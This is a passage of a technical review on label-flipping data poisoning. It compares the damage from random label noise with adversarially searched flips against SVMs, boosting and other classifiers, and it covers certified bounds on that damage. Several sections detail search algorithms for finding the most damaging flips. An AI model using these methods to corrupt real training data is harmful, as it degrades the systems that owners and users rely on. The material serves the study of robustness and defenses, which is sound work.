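By this worst-case measure, an adversary does more damage by choosing which examples to corrupt than by rewriting their features. Choosing the examples and flipping only their labels forces an error of 20%, while rewriting random examples forces 11.1%. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of letting the adversary choose the examples when the learner has a realistic amount of computing time. If the learner must cope with every distribution of inputs, any class of rules it can learn under malicious noise can also be learned under the same rate of nasty noise, with almost the same error. If the learner only has to cope with one known distribution, then under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any chosen ratio, some class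 tolerates that many times as much malicious noise as nasty noise.

The last column of the table comes from Blanc, who found learners that reach these lower errors by answering some inputs at random. A random answer on the disputed input is wrong half the time whichever rule is true, which halves the error. Blanc also shows that a fixed classifier must have the higher error only when some inputs recur often in the data. Photographs rarely repeat exactly, so the 2η floor need not apply to an image data set. All these floors describe the hardest possible problem, so the damage on a particular data set may be smaller.

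### Random flips that defeat boosting

Random flips can do lasting damage when the learner minimizes a convex penalty, one whose graph never bends downwards. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) proves this for *boosting*, which combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote. Many boosting methods choose the weights to minimize a convex penalty that falls as the margin z grows. AdaBoost, the best known, uses e^(−z).

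Long and Servedio's data set has four examples with two features each, all labeled +1. They call (1, 0) the large-margin example, (γ, 5γ) the puller and the two copies of (γ, −γ) the penalizers, where γ is a small positive number. The classifier computes α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ and predicts +1 if the total is positive. Setting α₂ to zero and α₁ to any positive number classifies all four examples correctly.

Now let each label flip with probability η. A large α₁ gives the large-margin example a high total, which incurs a very large penalty whenever its label is flipped, so the learner keeps α₁ moderate. The other three examples then have totals close to zero, and raising α₂ lowers their combined penalty because the puller's second feature is 5γ, while each of the two penalizers' is only −γ. The learner therefore raises α₂ above α₁, which misclassifies both penalizers.

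With AdaBoost's penalty, 10% noise and γ = 0.05, the average penalty is lowest at about α₁ = 1.27 and α₂ = 2.01. Each penalizer then has a weighted total of −0.037, so the classifier gets both penalizers wrong, which is two of the four examples. The average penalty at these weights is 0.84, lower than the 0.87 for the best weights that leave α₂ at zero and classify all four examples correctly. On clean labels the learner could drive the penalty towards zero without any errors, so flipping 10% of the labels at random raises the error rate from zero to 50%.

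More data does not help, because the calculation already uses the exact noise probabilities. The flips are also uniform, so the 0-1 loss is the only one of the identity's three assumptions that is not met. Long and Servedio prove that for every noise rate between 0 and 50% and every convex penalty that meets mild conditions, some γ produces the same failure. Stopping training early or limiting the weights in advance does not prevent it.

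They also tested a larger version with 4,000 examples, 21 two-valued features and 10% random flips. Over 100 data sets, AdaBoost's average training error was 33%. LogitBoost and MadaBoost, two variants with milder penalties, averaged 30% and 27%. The paper does not specify whether these errors are measured against the flipped labels or the original ones. If they used the flipped labels, the errors on the original labels would be roughly 29%, 25% and 21%, by the noisy-risk identity. Either way, a simple majority vote over the features would have classified every example correctly.

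Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, dispute the usual lesson that noise defeats convex boosting. They attribute the failure to the linear classifier, because its weights force a trade-off between the examples. According to the paper's preprint, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), a convex booster that builds decision trees on the same data learns the best predictor at any noise level. Long and Servedio had made the compatible point that a classifier free to take any form could give every example an equally cautious score, so no flip would cause an especially large loss.

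The failure therefore needs both a convex penalty and a restricted model, and linear SVMs and logistic regression have both. The data set is artificial, and nothing in the proof suggests that such severe cases are common. But for these models, large damage from random flips can't be attributed to sampling error without checking whether it shrinks as the training set grows.

### Random flips across model types

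Two recent studies measured the effect of random label flips on several kinds of model. Both call the flips attacks, but neither searched for damaging ones, so this report treats their figures as results for random flips.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing pictures in ten classes. They chose which examples to flip uniformly at random and gave each a random wrong label, so their flips are a proper uniform baseline. The table gives the damage in percentage points. A *random forest* takes a vote over many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data.

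| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Damage at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

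At 20% noise in ten classes, the factor in the noisy-risk identity is still 0.78, so most of the signal remains. The linear models probably lose accuracy because they fit some of the wrong labels, since they have 784 pixel weights for each class and only 8,000 images to learn them from. The convex penalty may also contribute, but the experiment can't separate the two causes because it uses only one training set size.

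Khan and Abusaqer ran everything with a single random seed, so small differences in their results may be due to chance. The random forest's accuracy losses equal 4 to 15 of the 2,000 test images. Neither these losses nor the linear SVM's losses on Fashion-MNIST rise steadily with the budget. The difference between the forest and the linear models is much larger than these irregularities.

Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, trained ten kinds of model to sort 8,054 malware samples into seven families. They flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels at random, using the same percentage in each family, but they do not explain how they chose the replacement labels. The SVM's accuracy, about 96% on clean data, hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. It dropped slightly at 70% and collapsed at higher rates.

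This curve suggests how the flips were spread. If all the wrong labels in a family had been flipped to the same other family, they would have outnumbered the right ones above 50% noise, and the SVM could not have stayed accurate past 60%. The wrong labels must have been divided among several families. With an even spread, the threshold for seven classes is 86%, and the factor in the identity falls from 0.18 at 70% noise to 0.07 at 80%. A finite training set would probably fail somewhere in this range. The flat curve also rules out flips in the test set, where one sentence in the paper's introduction places them, because wrong test labels would have lowered the measured accuracy from the start.

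A small neural network did slightly better than the SVM, and a gradient boosting machine, which adds decision trees one after another, was also robust. XGBoost and LightGBM, two faster versions of the same method, did much worse. So we can't predict from Long and Servedio's result how a tree-based booster will do in practice. On this data, image-based networks also lost accuracy early, while those Priebe and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 lost it slowly until close to the 90% threshold.

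The two comparisons disagree most about random forests. The forest was the most stable model on the image data, but on the malware data its accuracy fell almost in a straight line up to 60% noise, and Bhargava and Stamp rank it as the least robust of their models. The SVMs show the reverse pattern. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the studies differ in data, features and settings, and the image experiments stop at 20% noise. A random baseline from one data set can't replace a missing one on another, even for the same type of model.

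## Searching for the most damaging flips

Measuring the damage from chosen flips requires a search, whereas random flips need only a random draw and a training run. Published searches differ in how they score a set of flips and in how many classifiers they train. On the same data, that number ranges from about ten to tens of thousands.

### The two-level problem

Write y for the correct training labels and z for the labels after flipping. The attacker wants to

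maximize Err(f_z) over all z that differ from y in at most k places,

where f_z is the classifier that minimizes the training penalty on the labels z, and Err is its error rate on clean data. The problem has two levels because the attacker's maximization contains the learner's minimization. The attacker can't treat the classifier as fixed, since each flip changes it and so changes the harm that every other flip would do.

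Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the worst 20 flips among 300 examples, which meant checking more than 7 × 10³⁰ sets. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. The search is a two-level problem, and such problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear. The error rate also changes in jumps and often gives no direction for the search, so most practical searches replace it with a smoother score.

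### Choosing flips by the change in penalty

The cheapest of the searches that fix their flips before training is ALFA, which Xiao, Xiao and Eckert introduced for SVMs. It looks for labels z that the clean classifier fits badly and the retrained classifier fits well. In other words, it minimizes

(penalty of f_z on the labels z) − (penalty of f_y on the labels z),

where f_y is the classifier trained on the correct labels. The learner's own training already lowers the first term, so the learner and the attacker no longer pull in opposite directions, and one minimization replaces the two levels. A classifier that fits such labels well must have moved away from the clean one, and the attacker hopes that it now does badly on correct labels.

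ALFA gives each example a number qᵢ between 0 and 1 that states how far its label is flipped. It then repeats two steps:

- Keep the classifier fixed and find the values of q that minimize the difference above within the budget.
- Keep q fixed and train an SVM on a doubled training set, in which each example appears with its correct label at weight 1 − qᵢ and with the wrong label at weight qᵢ.

If every flip counts equally toward the attacker's budget, the step that finds q only requires sorting the examples. Let m be an example's margin under the clean classifier and m′ its margin under the retrained one, both measured with the correct label. For margins between −1 and 1, flipping the example changes the difference in proportion to 2(m′ − m), so ALFA flips the k examples whose margins have fallen the most. Before the first pass there is no retrained classifier, so ALFA sets all penalties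 under it to zero. The first pass therefore flips the k examples with the largest clean margins, which are farthest from the decision boundary. Later passes adjust this set using the retrained classifier's margins.

The search usually settles after 5 to 10 passes, and took about three seconds for 300 examples on 2012 hardware. The difference that ALFA minimizes can't rise from one pass to the next, but the search can settle on a set that no single step improves even when a better set exists. Flipping an example also tends to lower its margin in the next classifier, which makes the search more likely to keep it in the set.

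### Tilting the decision boundary

The weights of a linear model form a vector w perpendicular to the decision boundary, so turning w by an angle θ turns the boundary by the same angle. If the data form a round cloud and the boundary passes through its center, this changes the predictions for a share θ/180° of the points. The angle can therefore serve as a measure of the damage. Xiao and colleagues use it as the score in a search they call alfa-tilt.

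The search ranks the training examples by

vᵢ = αᵢ/C − 0.1 sᵢ − 0.1 rᵢ.

Here αᵢ is the example's weight in the clean SVM and C is the largest weight allowed. The other two terms are the example's margin under the clean SVM, sᵢ, and its margin under a randomly generated SVM, rᵢ, each divided by the largest such margin. The search flips the k examples with the lowest vᵢ, trains an SVM on the result and measures the angle. It repeats this with new random SVMs and keeps the set of flips that turned the boundary the most. Each trial requires one training run, whatever the budget.

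Examples with a low vᵢ have no weight in the clean SVM and lie well on the correct side of its boundary. The random SVM favors positive examples on one side of a random plane and negative examples on the other, so that the flips turn the boundary in the same direction. The printed formula maximizes the cosine of the angle, which would select the smallest tilt, but according to the paper's text, the search should select the largest.

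The angle does not change when the boundary shifts without turning. The ten-point example has only one feature, so its boundary can't turn unless the line's slope changes sign. Flipping +5 and +4 in that example does 30% damage but leaves the angle at zero.

### Following the gradient

Other searches improve a single set of flips step by step. They allow partial flips and compute the *gradient* of the score, which is how fast the score changes as each label moves. They then move all the labels a little in the direction that raises the score, retrain the model and repeat.

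Zhao, An and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, choose flips that move the trained model towards a target classifier. For an attack on accuracy, the target is the classifier trained with every label reversed. Reversing every label reverses a linear model's weights, so moving towards the target means turning away from the clean classifier. The score is again an angle, but the weight vector here includes the constant b, so a shift of the boundary also affects the score.

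The gradient depends on how the trained weights change when a label changes. The weights of an SVM are w = Σ αᵢ zᵢ xᵢ, and Zhao and colleagues approximate their derivative with respect to zᵢ as αᵢxᵢ, treating the αᵢ as constant. The approximation also applies to logistic regression and some other linear and kernel models. After each step, the search turns the partial flips with the largest values into full flips and retrains the model. Zhao and colleagues report that their search scales much better than ALFA, which has to solve two growing optimization problems in every pass. They ran the search 50 times for each attack and kept the best result.

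Xiao and colleagues derive exactly how an SVM responds to a slight change in its training labels, and use this in their alfa-cr search. The training examples fall into three groups: those with margins above 1, which have weight 0; those with margins below 1, which have the full weight C; and those with margins of exactly 1. As long as no example changes group, a slight change to the labels affects only the constant b and the weights of the examples at exactly 1, and a set of linear equations gives the changes. Larger changes move examples between groups, so the search retrains the SVM after every step. At regular intervals, it allows one more full flip and applies the allowed number to the labels that have moved the furthest. The search needs at least k training runs. Its score is the SVM's penalty on the correctly labeled training examples, which is a closer measure of the damage than an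 angle.

Both searches can miss examples with margins above 1. Slightly changing the label of such an example doesn't change the SVM, so the gradient is zero, even though a full flip could move the boundary a long way. Alfa-tilt prefers these examples. The search by Zhao and colleagues can still find them because it uses random starting points. Alfa-cr starts from the correct labels, so it can't flip such an example until other flips have moved its margin to 1 or below. Strong regularization reduces the problem because it leaves few margins above 1. Neither search is guaranteed to find the most damaging flips, and rounding partial flips to full ones can lower the score.

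### Greedy search with full retraining

The attack in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* measures the learner's response directly. At every step, it flips each remaining label in turn, trains a classifier from scratch and records the average penalty on a separate validation set. It keeps the flip with the highest penalty and moves on to the next step. With n training examples, this takes

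n + (n − 1) + … + (n − k + 1) = kn − k(k − 1)/2

training runs. The experiments used 100 training examples, so 20 flips took 1,810 runs on each of ten random splits of the data. A 3% budget on the full MNIST training set would take about 106 million. If training itself involves chance, the runs should also share a random seed, or the search may pick a flip whose classifier merely had an unlucky run.

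Retraining accounts for how a new flip interacts with the flips already in the set, but not with those the search has yet to add. In the ten-point example, flipping +2 alone or +3 alone causes no errors, but flipping both moves the boundary to 2.2 and causes two errors. A greedy search happens to do well in this example because flipping +5 and +4 does even more harm.

A small spam filter shows how the search can fail. It trains on ten correctly labeled emails from four senders and gives each sender's future mail the majority label from that sender's training emails.

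| Sender | Training emails | Share of future mail |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 1 | 10% |
| D | 5 | 40% |

The budget is two flips. Flipping one of A's labels does no damage, because the other two still form a majority. Flipping B's only label does 10% damage, so a greedy search that scores flips by their damage flips B's or C's label first, then the other, and ends at 20%. The most damaging pair is any two of A's three labels, which does 40%. Two random flips do 6.7% on average. Using the greedy result would put the gap between adversarial and random flips at 13.3 points, when the true gap is 33.3.

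A smooth penalty can help because it increases as a flip shrinks the margin, even if the prediction doesn't change. Suppose the filter's total for a sender is the average of that sender's training labels, and flips are scored by hinge loss. One flip at A cuts the margin from 1 to 1/3 and adds 0.27 to the average penalty, while one flip at B adds only 0.20. The greedy search now flips two of A's labels, which is the best pair.

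The same penalty can also lead the search to a worse choice. Suppose A sends 25% of future mail, D sends 55%, and the budget is two flips. A flip at D adds 0.22, compared with 0.20 at B and 0.17 at A, so the search flips two of D's labels. The damage is zero because D still has a majority of three to two, and changing it would take a third flip. Flipping two of A's labels would have done 25% damage.

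Choosing flips one at a time is guaranteed to find the most damaging set when their effects simply add up, as they do for a single prediction of the strongly regularized two-class SVM that Mohgaonkar and colleagues use. The guarantee does not extend to accuracy over a whole test set, because the attacker must then choose one set of flips to affect many predictions.

### Growing several sets at once

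The search that Xiao and colleagues call correlated clusters works on several sets of flips at once. It starts with M sets of one random flip each. For each set, it tests an average of k randomly selected changes, each of which either flips one more label or restores a flipped one. It trains a new model for each change and scores the change by the number of errors the model makes on the correctly labeled training examples.

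The search then makes the best change found across all the sets and adds the result as a new set. If the new set exceeds the budget, the search restores the flipped label whose restoration reduces the damage least. It then tests a random selection of changes to the new set and discards the least damaging set. The search repeats these steps N times and returns the most damaging set found.

This gives the search a chance to pair a flip that does no harm alone with one that makes it harmful. In the spam example, any set that starts with one of A's labels is one change away from the best pair. Suppose for simplicity that the search scores errors by each sender's share of future mail. With ten starting sets and a budget of two flips, it has about a 68% chance of testing such a pair before growing any set.

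The search takes roughly (M + N)(k + 1) training runs, plus those for restoring labels. N must be at least k, so the number of runs grows at least with the square of the budget k. The search is also not guaranteed to find the most damaging flips. If a combination of five flips does no damage until the fifth, the search would find it only by luck, because the first four flips would appear useless.

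### Choosing flips during training

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi choose new flips in every round without extra training runs. The learner computes the gradient of the average penalty and moves the weights a small step against it. Let G be the gradient under correct labels and g the gradient under flipped ones. A step of size t against g changes the clean penalty by about −t⟨G, g⟩, where ⟨G, g⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The attacker therefore chooses the flips that make ⟨G, g⟩ as low as possible. If ⟨G, g⟩ is negative, a small enough training step increases the clean penalty.

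The derivation uses softmax regression, a linear model with one row of weights for each class. Write G_c for the row of G that belongs to class c. Relabeling an example x from its correct class y to class c lowers ⟨G, g⟩ in proportion to

⟨G_c, x⟩ − ⟨G_y, x⟩.

For each example it controls, the attacker finds the class that makes this score largest. It then flips the examples with the largest positive scores until the budget runs out. This rule is exactly optimal for the round because the examples' contributions to ⟨G, g⟩ add up and only the budget links them. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove this for learners that average the gradients of all examples.

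The flips are optimal for ⟨G, g⟩ at a single step, not necessarily for the accuracy of the final model. For example, when a model has finished training on clean data, its gradient G is zero, so every score is zero and the rule flips nothing. Yet training the same model on a fixed set of wrong labels could do a great deal of damage. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe the goal for the whole run as combinatorial, since it depends on all later steps, and they leave the search for globally optimal flips to future work.

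The table gives the number of training runs that each search needs to choose 50 flips among 500 examples.

| Search | Score | Training runs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFA | Change in penalty on the flipped labels | About 6 to 11 | Its objective never rises |
| Alfa-tilt | Angle of the boundary | One per trial | None |
| Alfa-cr | Penalty on correct training labels | At least 50 | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Angle, including the constant b | One per step, for each of 50 starts | None |
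| Greedy with retraining | Penalty on validation data | 23,775 | None |
| Correlated clusters | Errors on correct training labels | At least about 2,600 | None |
| Selection in each round | Alignment with the clean gradient | None beyond the victim's own | Optimal for one step |

Choosing new flips in each training round requires access to the model during training, so the results should be compared with a random baseline that also draws new flips each round. Every other search gives a lower bound on the same worst-case damage, so an experimenter can run several and keep the most damaging set of flips, as long as they choose it using data outside the test set.

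### Bounding the damage from above

A search and a certificate bracket the worst case only if both refer to the same classifier, training set and budget.

An early certificate, in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, covers the classifier that in effect votes over randomly relabeled copies of the training set. Each label in a copy has a probability q of being wrong. An attacker who has flipped r labels changes the probability of each possible copy, but only slightly if r is small. If the winning class has a share p of the vote, the prediction can't change as long as

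r ≤ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

With q at 10%, a prediction must have a vote share of about 99.3% to survive one flip. To survive 100 flips, the share must be within about 10⁻¹⁵³ of 1, which is too close to establish by sampling label sets. The paper therefore uses least-squares classifiers, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, and bounds the vote share with a formula. Raising q to 40% widens the allowed gap for 100 flips to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the extra noise also makes the votes less decisive. A calculation that takes more compute certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote share.

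In 2020 this method reached the following results:

- On a data set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, 81.3% of test predictions were correct and provably survived any 23 flips.
- On CIFAR-10, half of the test predictions were correct and survived any 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. The certified accuracy stayed above chance up to 427 flips.

The same paper attacked an ordinary network on the dog and fish images and could overturn more than 99% of its predictions with at most 23 label flips per prediction. This figure and the previous one describe different classifiers, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity. The attack chose new flips for each test image, so the 99% figure does not measure the damage from any single set of 23 flips.

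Another kind of certificate splits the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a vote. A flipped label can affect only one classifier. Suppose that 11 classifiers vote 10 to 1 for the correct class. An attacker has to change five votes, so if one flip might be enough to change a vote, the certificate covers only four flips. If changing each vote provably takes 60 flips, it covers 299.

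Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace the assumption that one flip is enough to change a vote with an exact or bounded count of the flips needed to change each voter's prediction. With ten very wide networks on CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified test images were guaranteed to keep their predictions under any 219 flips. With 1,000 networks, the figure was 173. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 networks and only 82 with 1,200. Earlier work had split the training data into many small parts to get strong guarantees, and these results suggest that much of the need for so many parts came from the pessimistic assumption. The resulting limits on damage are still loose, since at 219 flips the guarantee for the ten networks only rules out losing more than half of the clean accuracy.

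Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compute both ends of the bracket together. They write the choice of flips, every training step and the test errors as one system of equations and inequalities, in which some variables are yes-or-no. Because one set of flips must produce all the test errors, the resulting limit avoids the slack in certificates that treat each prediction separately.

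A solver first lets the yes-or-no variables take values in between, such as half a flip. This only adds options for the attacker, so the greatest damage in the relaxed problem is an upper bound on the true worst case. The solver then tightens the bound by splitting the problem into two branches, with one variable set to yes in the first and no in the second. It drops any branch whose upper bound is no higher than the damage from the best real attack found so far. When that damage equals the overall upper bound, the solver has found the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the worst case lies between the two values.

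Sosnin and colleagues tested label flips on an artificial data set with 100 training points and 40 test points, using a linear SVM on nine features. With an hour per problem, the solver proved the worst case for up to five flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels to flip. For six or more flips, it gave only upper and lower bounds on the worst case. Earlier certificates that follow training step by step guaranteed only 0% accuracy in every setting they tried. The exact results hold for one set of starting weights and one order of the training data, and every model in the experiments was a single linear layer.

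A local search can improve the attack by swapping flipped labels for unflipped ones and retraining the model on many candidate sets in parallel. If no single swap helps, it tries two at once, then three, and so on. In the spam example, exchanging either B or C for one of A's labels lowers the damage from 20% to 10%, but exchanging both raises it to 40%. Trying two swaps at once therefore lets the search escape the set where the greedy search got stuck. For up to about four flips, it can try every set.

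In a test on flower measurements, where the attacker could also replace the features, tighter limits on the variables lowered the upper bound faster but hardly improved the attack. Adding the local search quickly produced strong attacks and greatly shortened the time to a proof. The solver can also start from any set of flips within the budget, including the result of a search that takes less computation, such as ALFA.

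## Measuring the gap on linear and kernel classifiers

Most published comparisons of random and adversarially chosen label flips on linear and kernel classifiers use SVMs. Chosen flips usually do far more damage than the same number of random flips, but the gap varies with the kernel, the data and the method used to choose the flips.

### An early attack on SVMs

Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM by flipping labels. Their search was the forerunner of alfa-tilt. According to Xiao and colleagues, it generated many candidate sets of flips and kept the one with the highest test error. If Biggio and colleagues also measured the damage on those test examples, the damage they reported is probably too high.

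Biggio and colleagues also tried random flips on an artificial data set. *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers* (Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2021) reports that randomly flipping 40% of that data set's labels reduced accuracy by about 25%. The more damage random flips do, the less room there is for a gap. If the clean accuracy was close to 100% and random flips lowered it by 25 points, chosen flips could lower it only about 25 points further before the classifier did worse than a coin toss.

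### Equal budgets on artificial data

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested two kernels on two artificial data sets with two features each. The classes form a linear pattern in one and a parabolic pattern in the other. The linear kernel gives a straight decision boundary. The *radial basis function* (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), gives a higher similarity to examples that are closer together, which lets the boundary bend.

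The experiments included two simple rules besides random flips and ALFA. *Nearest-first* flips the examples closest to the clean decision boundary, like a careless labeler who gets the hard cases wrong. *Farthest-first* flips the examples farthest from it, like a malicious labeler who mislabels the easy ones. Each rule flipped 20 of 100 training labels, and the test set had 800 other examples. The table gives the error rates in percent and the gap between ALFA and random flips in percentage points.

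| Pattern | Kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest-first | Farthest-first | ALFA | Damage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 | 19.9 |
| Linear | RBF | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 | 28.4 |
| Parabolic | Linear | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 | 19.2 |
| Parabolic | RBF | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 | 31.4 |

In the first row, random flips added about one error on the 800 test predictions, and ALFA's flips added 160. The classifier in the third row has the wrong shape for its data. Its clean error is already 23.5%, so it has less accuracy to lose, and ALFA reduces its accuracy almost to chance.

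The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of attack. If farthest-first had been the only attack, the four gaps would have been 7.6, 22.5, 11.7 and 3.5 points. The decimals overstate the precision of the random column, because the plots show only one set of random flips for each case.

Xiao and colleagues tested seven selection rules on similar data, with 200 training examples and a budget of 10%. The largest damage they reported was the 19.25 points mentioned earlier, from flips that the correlated-clusters search found for an RBF SVM on data with a parabolic boundary. Alfa-cr and alfa-tilt did more damage than ALFA on the linearly separable data but not on the parabolic data, so no single low-compute search would have given the largest gap every time. Their random baseline is the most damaging of ten draws, so these gaps are smaller than those in the table above would be under the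 same conditions.

### Matched-damage ratios on ten real data sets

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert also recorded the share of labels each rule had to flip before an SVM's error reached 50%. They drew training sets of 100, 200 and 300 examples from ten public data sets, with equally many examples of each class, and averaged the results over 60 repetitions. Because the 50% end point is the same for every rule, dividing the share flipped at random by the share flipped adversarially gives a matched-damage ratio, with no need to read values off a curve.

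The next table shows the ratios for 300 training examples. For the linear kernel, the chosen share comes from ALFA or farthest-first, whichever needed fewer flips. For the RBF kernel, ALFA always needed the fewest.

| Data set | Linear: random | Linear: chosen | Ratio | RBF: random | RBF: chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 44.5% | 26.7% | 1.7 | 36.1% | 14.1% | 2.6 |
| acoustic | 42.5% | 17.4% | 2.4 | 22.6% | 7.8% | 2.9 |
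| connect-4 | 42.2% | 21.4% | 2.0 | 25.2% | 6.8% | 3.7 |
| covtype | 36.9% | 21.7% | 1.7 | 11.6% | 3.9% | 3.0 |
| dna | 43.5% | 42.6% | 1.0 | 46.7% | 19.2% | 2.4 |
| gisette | 47.6% | 35.6% | 1.3 | 43.4% | 19.3% | 2.2 |
| ijcnn1 | 38.2% | 17.6% | 2.2 | 25.0% | 10.4% | 2.4 |
| letter | 41.5% | 17.4% | 2.4 | 35.3% | 11.9% | 3.0 |
| seismic | 41.3% | 28.1% | 1.5 | 29.3% | 9.6% | 3.1 |
| satimage | 46.4% | 22.3% | 2.1 | 43.4% | 23.3% | 1.9 |

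The median ratio is 1.8 for the linear kernel and 2.7 for the RBF kernel, so one chosen flip did as much damage as two or three random ones. These ratios seem modest next to gaps of 20 to 30 points because they are measured at total loss of accuracy, which takes many chosen flips to reach. The ratio can be at most 50% divided by the share of labels that must be flipped in a chosen attack, and that share is large. On dna with the linear kernel, the maximum is 1.2, so the measured ratio of 1.0 is not evidence about the size of the gap on dna at a budget of 5%.

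The ratios probably also understate the gap at 50% error. Under random flips, the average error should normally stay below 50% until half the labels are wrong. The random shares in the table are lower than half, most likely because each one averages the budgets at which individual runs reached 50% error, and an unlucky draw can reach it early. If the ratios were based on average damage, they would be closer to their ceilings, which are 2.9 for acoustic with the linear kernel (measured at 2.4) and 7.4 for connect-4 with the RBF kernel (measured at 3.7).

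Some of the RBF classifiers barely worked even with clean labels. On covtype with 100 training examples, two or three random flips were enough to reach an error of 50%. Judging by the axes of the plots for 200 training examples, the clean error was at least 35% on covtype, connect-4 and ijcnn1, so flips could add at most 15 points before the error reached 50%. The paper uses one regularization value for all data sets and describes no tuning of the kernel. If the kernel's width suits the data badly, the constant b can outweigh the contributions of the training examples. A few flips that put one class in the majority may then make the SVM predict that class everywhere, which gives an error of exactly 50% on a balanced test set.

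The nearest-first rule needed more flips than random selection in all 60 combinations of data set, kernel and training-set size, and often more than 70% of the labels. On these data sets, mistakes on hard examples were therefore less harmful than mistakes spread evenly. On the artificial data sets, however, nearest-first did slightly or clearly more damage than random flips in three of the four cases.

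Farthest-first needs only the clean classifier and no search. With the linear kernel, it matched or beat ALFA in 14 of 30 comparisons, although the paper says that ALFA flips fewer labels with both kernels. ALFA won all 30 comparisons with the RBF kernel.

### Tuned SVMs at a budget of 20%

In their real-data experiments, Xiao and colleagues used cross-validation to set the width of the RBF kernel as well, which avoids the problem of badly fitted kernels. They used 500 training examples and 500 test examples from each of five data sets: dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice.

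When 20% of the labels were wrong, the four searches raised the error to almost 50%, while random, nearest-first and farthest-first selection hardly reached 30%. The gap in damage is about 20 points, since the clean error cancels in the subtraction. Xiao and colleagues give these figures as an example, without tying them to one data set or kernel. The gap against an average random draw may be larger, because they may have kept the worst of ten random draws here too.

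At this budget, the matched-damage ratio can't exceed 2.5 for balanced classes. If nearly half the labels must be flipped at random to raise these SVMs' error to 50%, the true ratio is close to 2.5.

Four of the five data sets also appear in the earlier study, so they allow a rough check of the random baseline. With an untuned RBF kernel and 300 examples, random flips raised the error on acoustic to 50% at a budget of 22.6%. With tuned kernels and 500 examples, the error under random flips hardly reached 30% at a budget of 20%. Tuning, the larger training set or both seem to have made the SVMs much less sensitive to random flips. The adversarial searches still did severe damage after tuning, so the gap between adversarial and random flips can be larger for a tuned classifier.

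Correlated clusters was the most damaging search overall. It raised the error of RBF SVMs to almost 50% on dna and seismic. ALFA and alfa-tilt did about as much damage on acoustic and ijcnn1 in much less computing time. Farthest-first worked well against linear SVMs and poorly against RBF SVMs. Its weakness was milder against the untuned RBF SVMs, where it always needed fewer flips than random selection but never fewer than ALFA.

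### A linear SVM below chance

Zhao and colleagues compared their gradient search with ALFA and with random flips on five data sets of 130 to 10,000 points. The gradient search did considerably more damage than both. On W8a, which has 10,000 points and 300 features, it lowered an SVM's accuracy from 90% to 30% by flipping 30% of the labels.

Random flips should not bring the accuracy this low before half the labels are wrong, so the matched-damage ratio is above 50/30, or about 1.7. It can't be much larger than 3.3, since flipping every label uses only 3.3 times the budget.

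Zhao and colleagues ran the random baseline 50 times and kept the most damaging result. If the damage is roughly normally distributed, the worst of 50 runs lies about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, so the plotted gap is smaller than the gap from an average random run by about that amount. They also measured accuracy on the training examples instead of a separate test set. They must have scored it against the original labels, because an SVM would hardly score 30% on the labels it was trained to fit when always predicting the more common label scores at least 50%. A classifier that fits a flipped label therefore gets that example wrong, which can make the damage larger on training examples than on new data.

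### Studies that report only the chosen damage

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* tests a greedy attack but does not compare it with random flips, so its results can't show how much more damage the adversarial flips do. The attack targeted a linear classifier with hinge loss, trained on 100 points. When the attacker could flip up to 20% of the training labels, the average test error grew by a factor of 2.8 on a breast cancer data set, 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s, and 4.5 on Spambase, a set of spam and legitimate emails.

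A larger factor does not always mean more damage, because the damage also depends on the clean error. If the error grows from e to re, the damage is (r − 1)e. Multiplying a clean error of 2% by 6.0 adds 10 percentage points, while multiplying a clean error of 8% by 2.8 adds 14.4. The same paper tried a defense that relabels training examples to agree with their nearest neighbors. With 20% of the labels flipped, this defense brought the error back to about its clean level on the breast cancer and spam data. The damage figures therefore apply to a learner who does not check the labels.

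Vasu and colleagues reran the gradient search against logistic regression and compared it with their own filtered search, which applies the idea behind ALFA to a preselected part of the training set. The table gives clean error in percent and damage in percentage points, with the gradient search first and the filtered search second.

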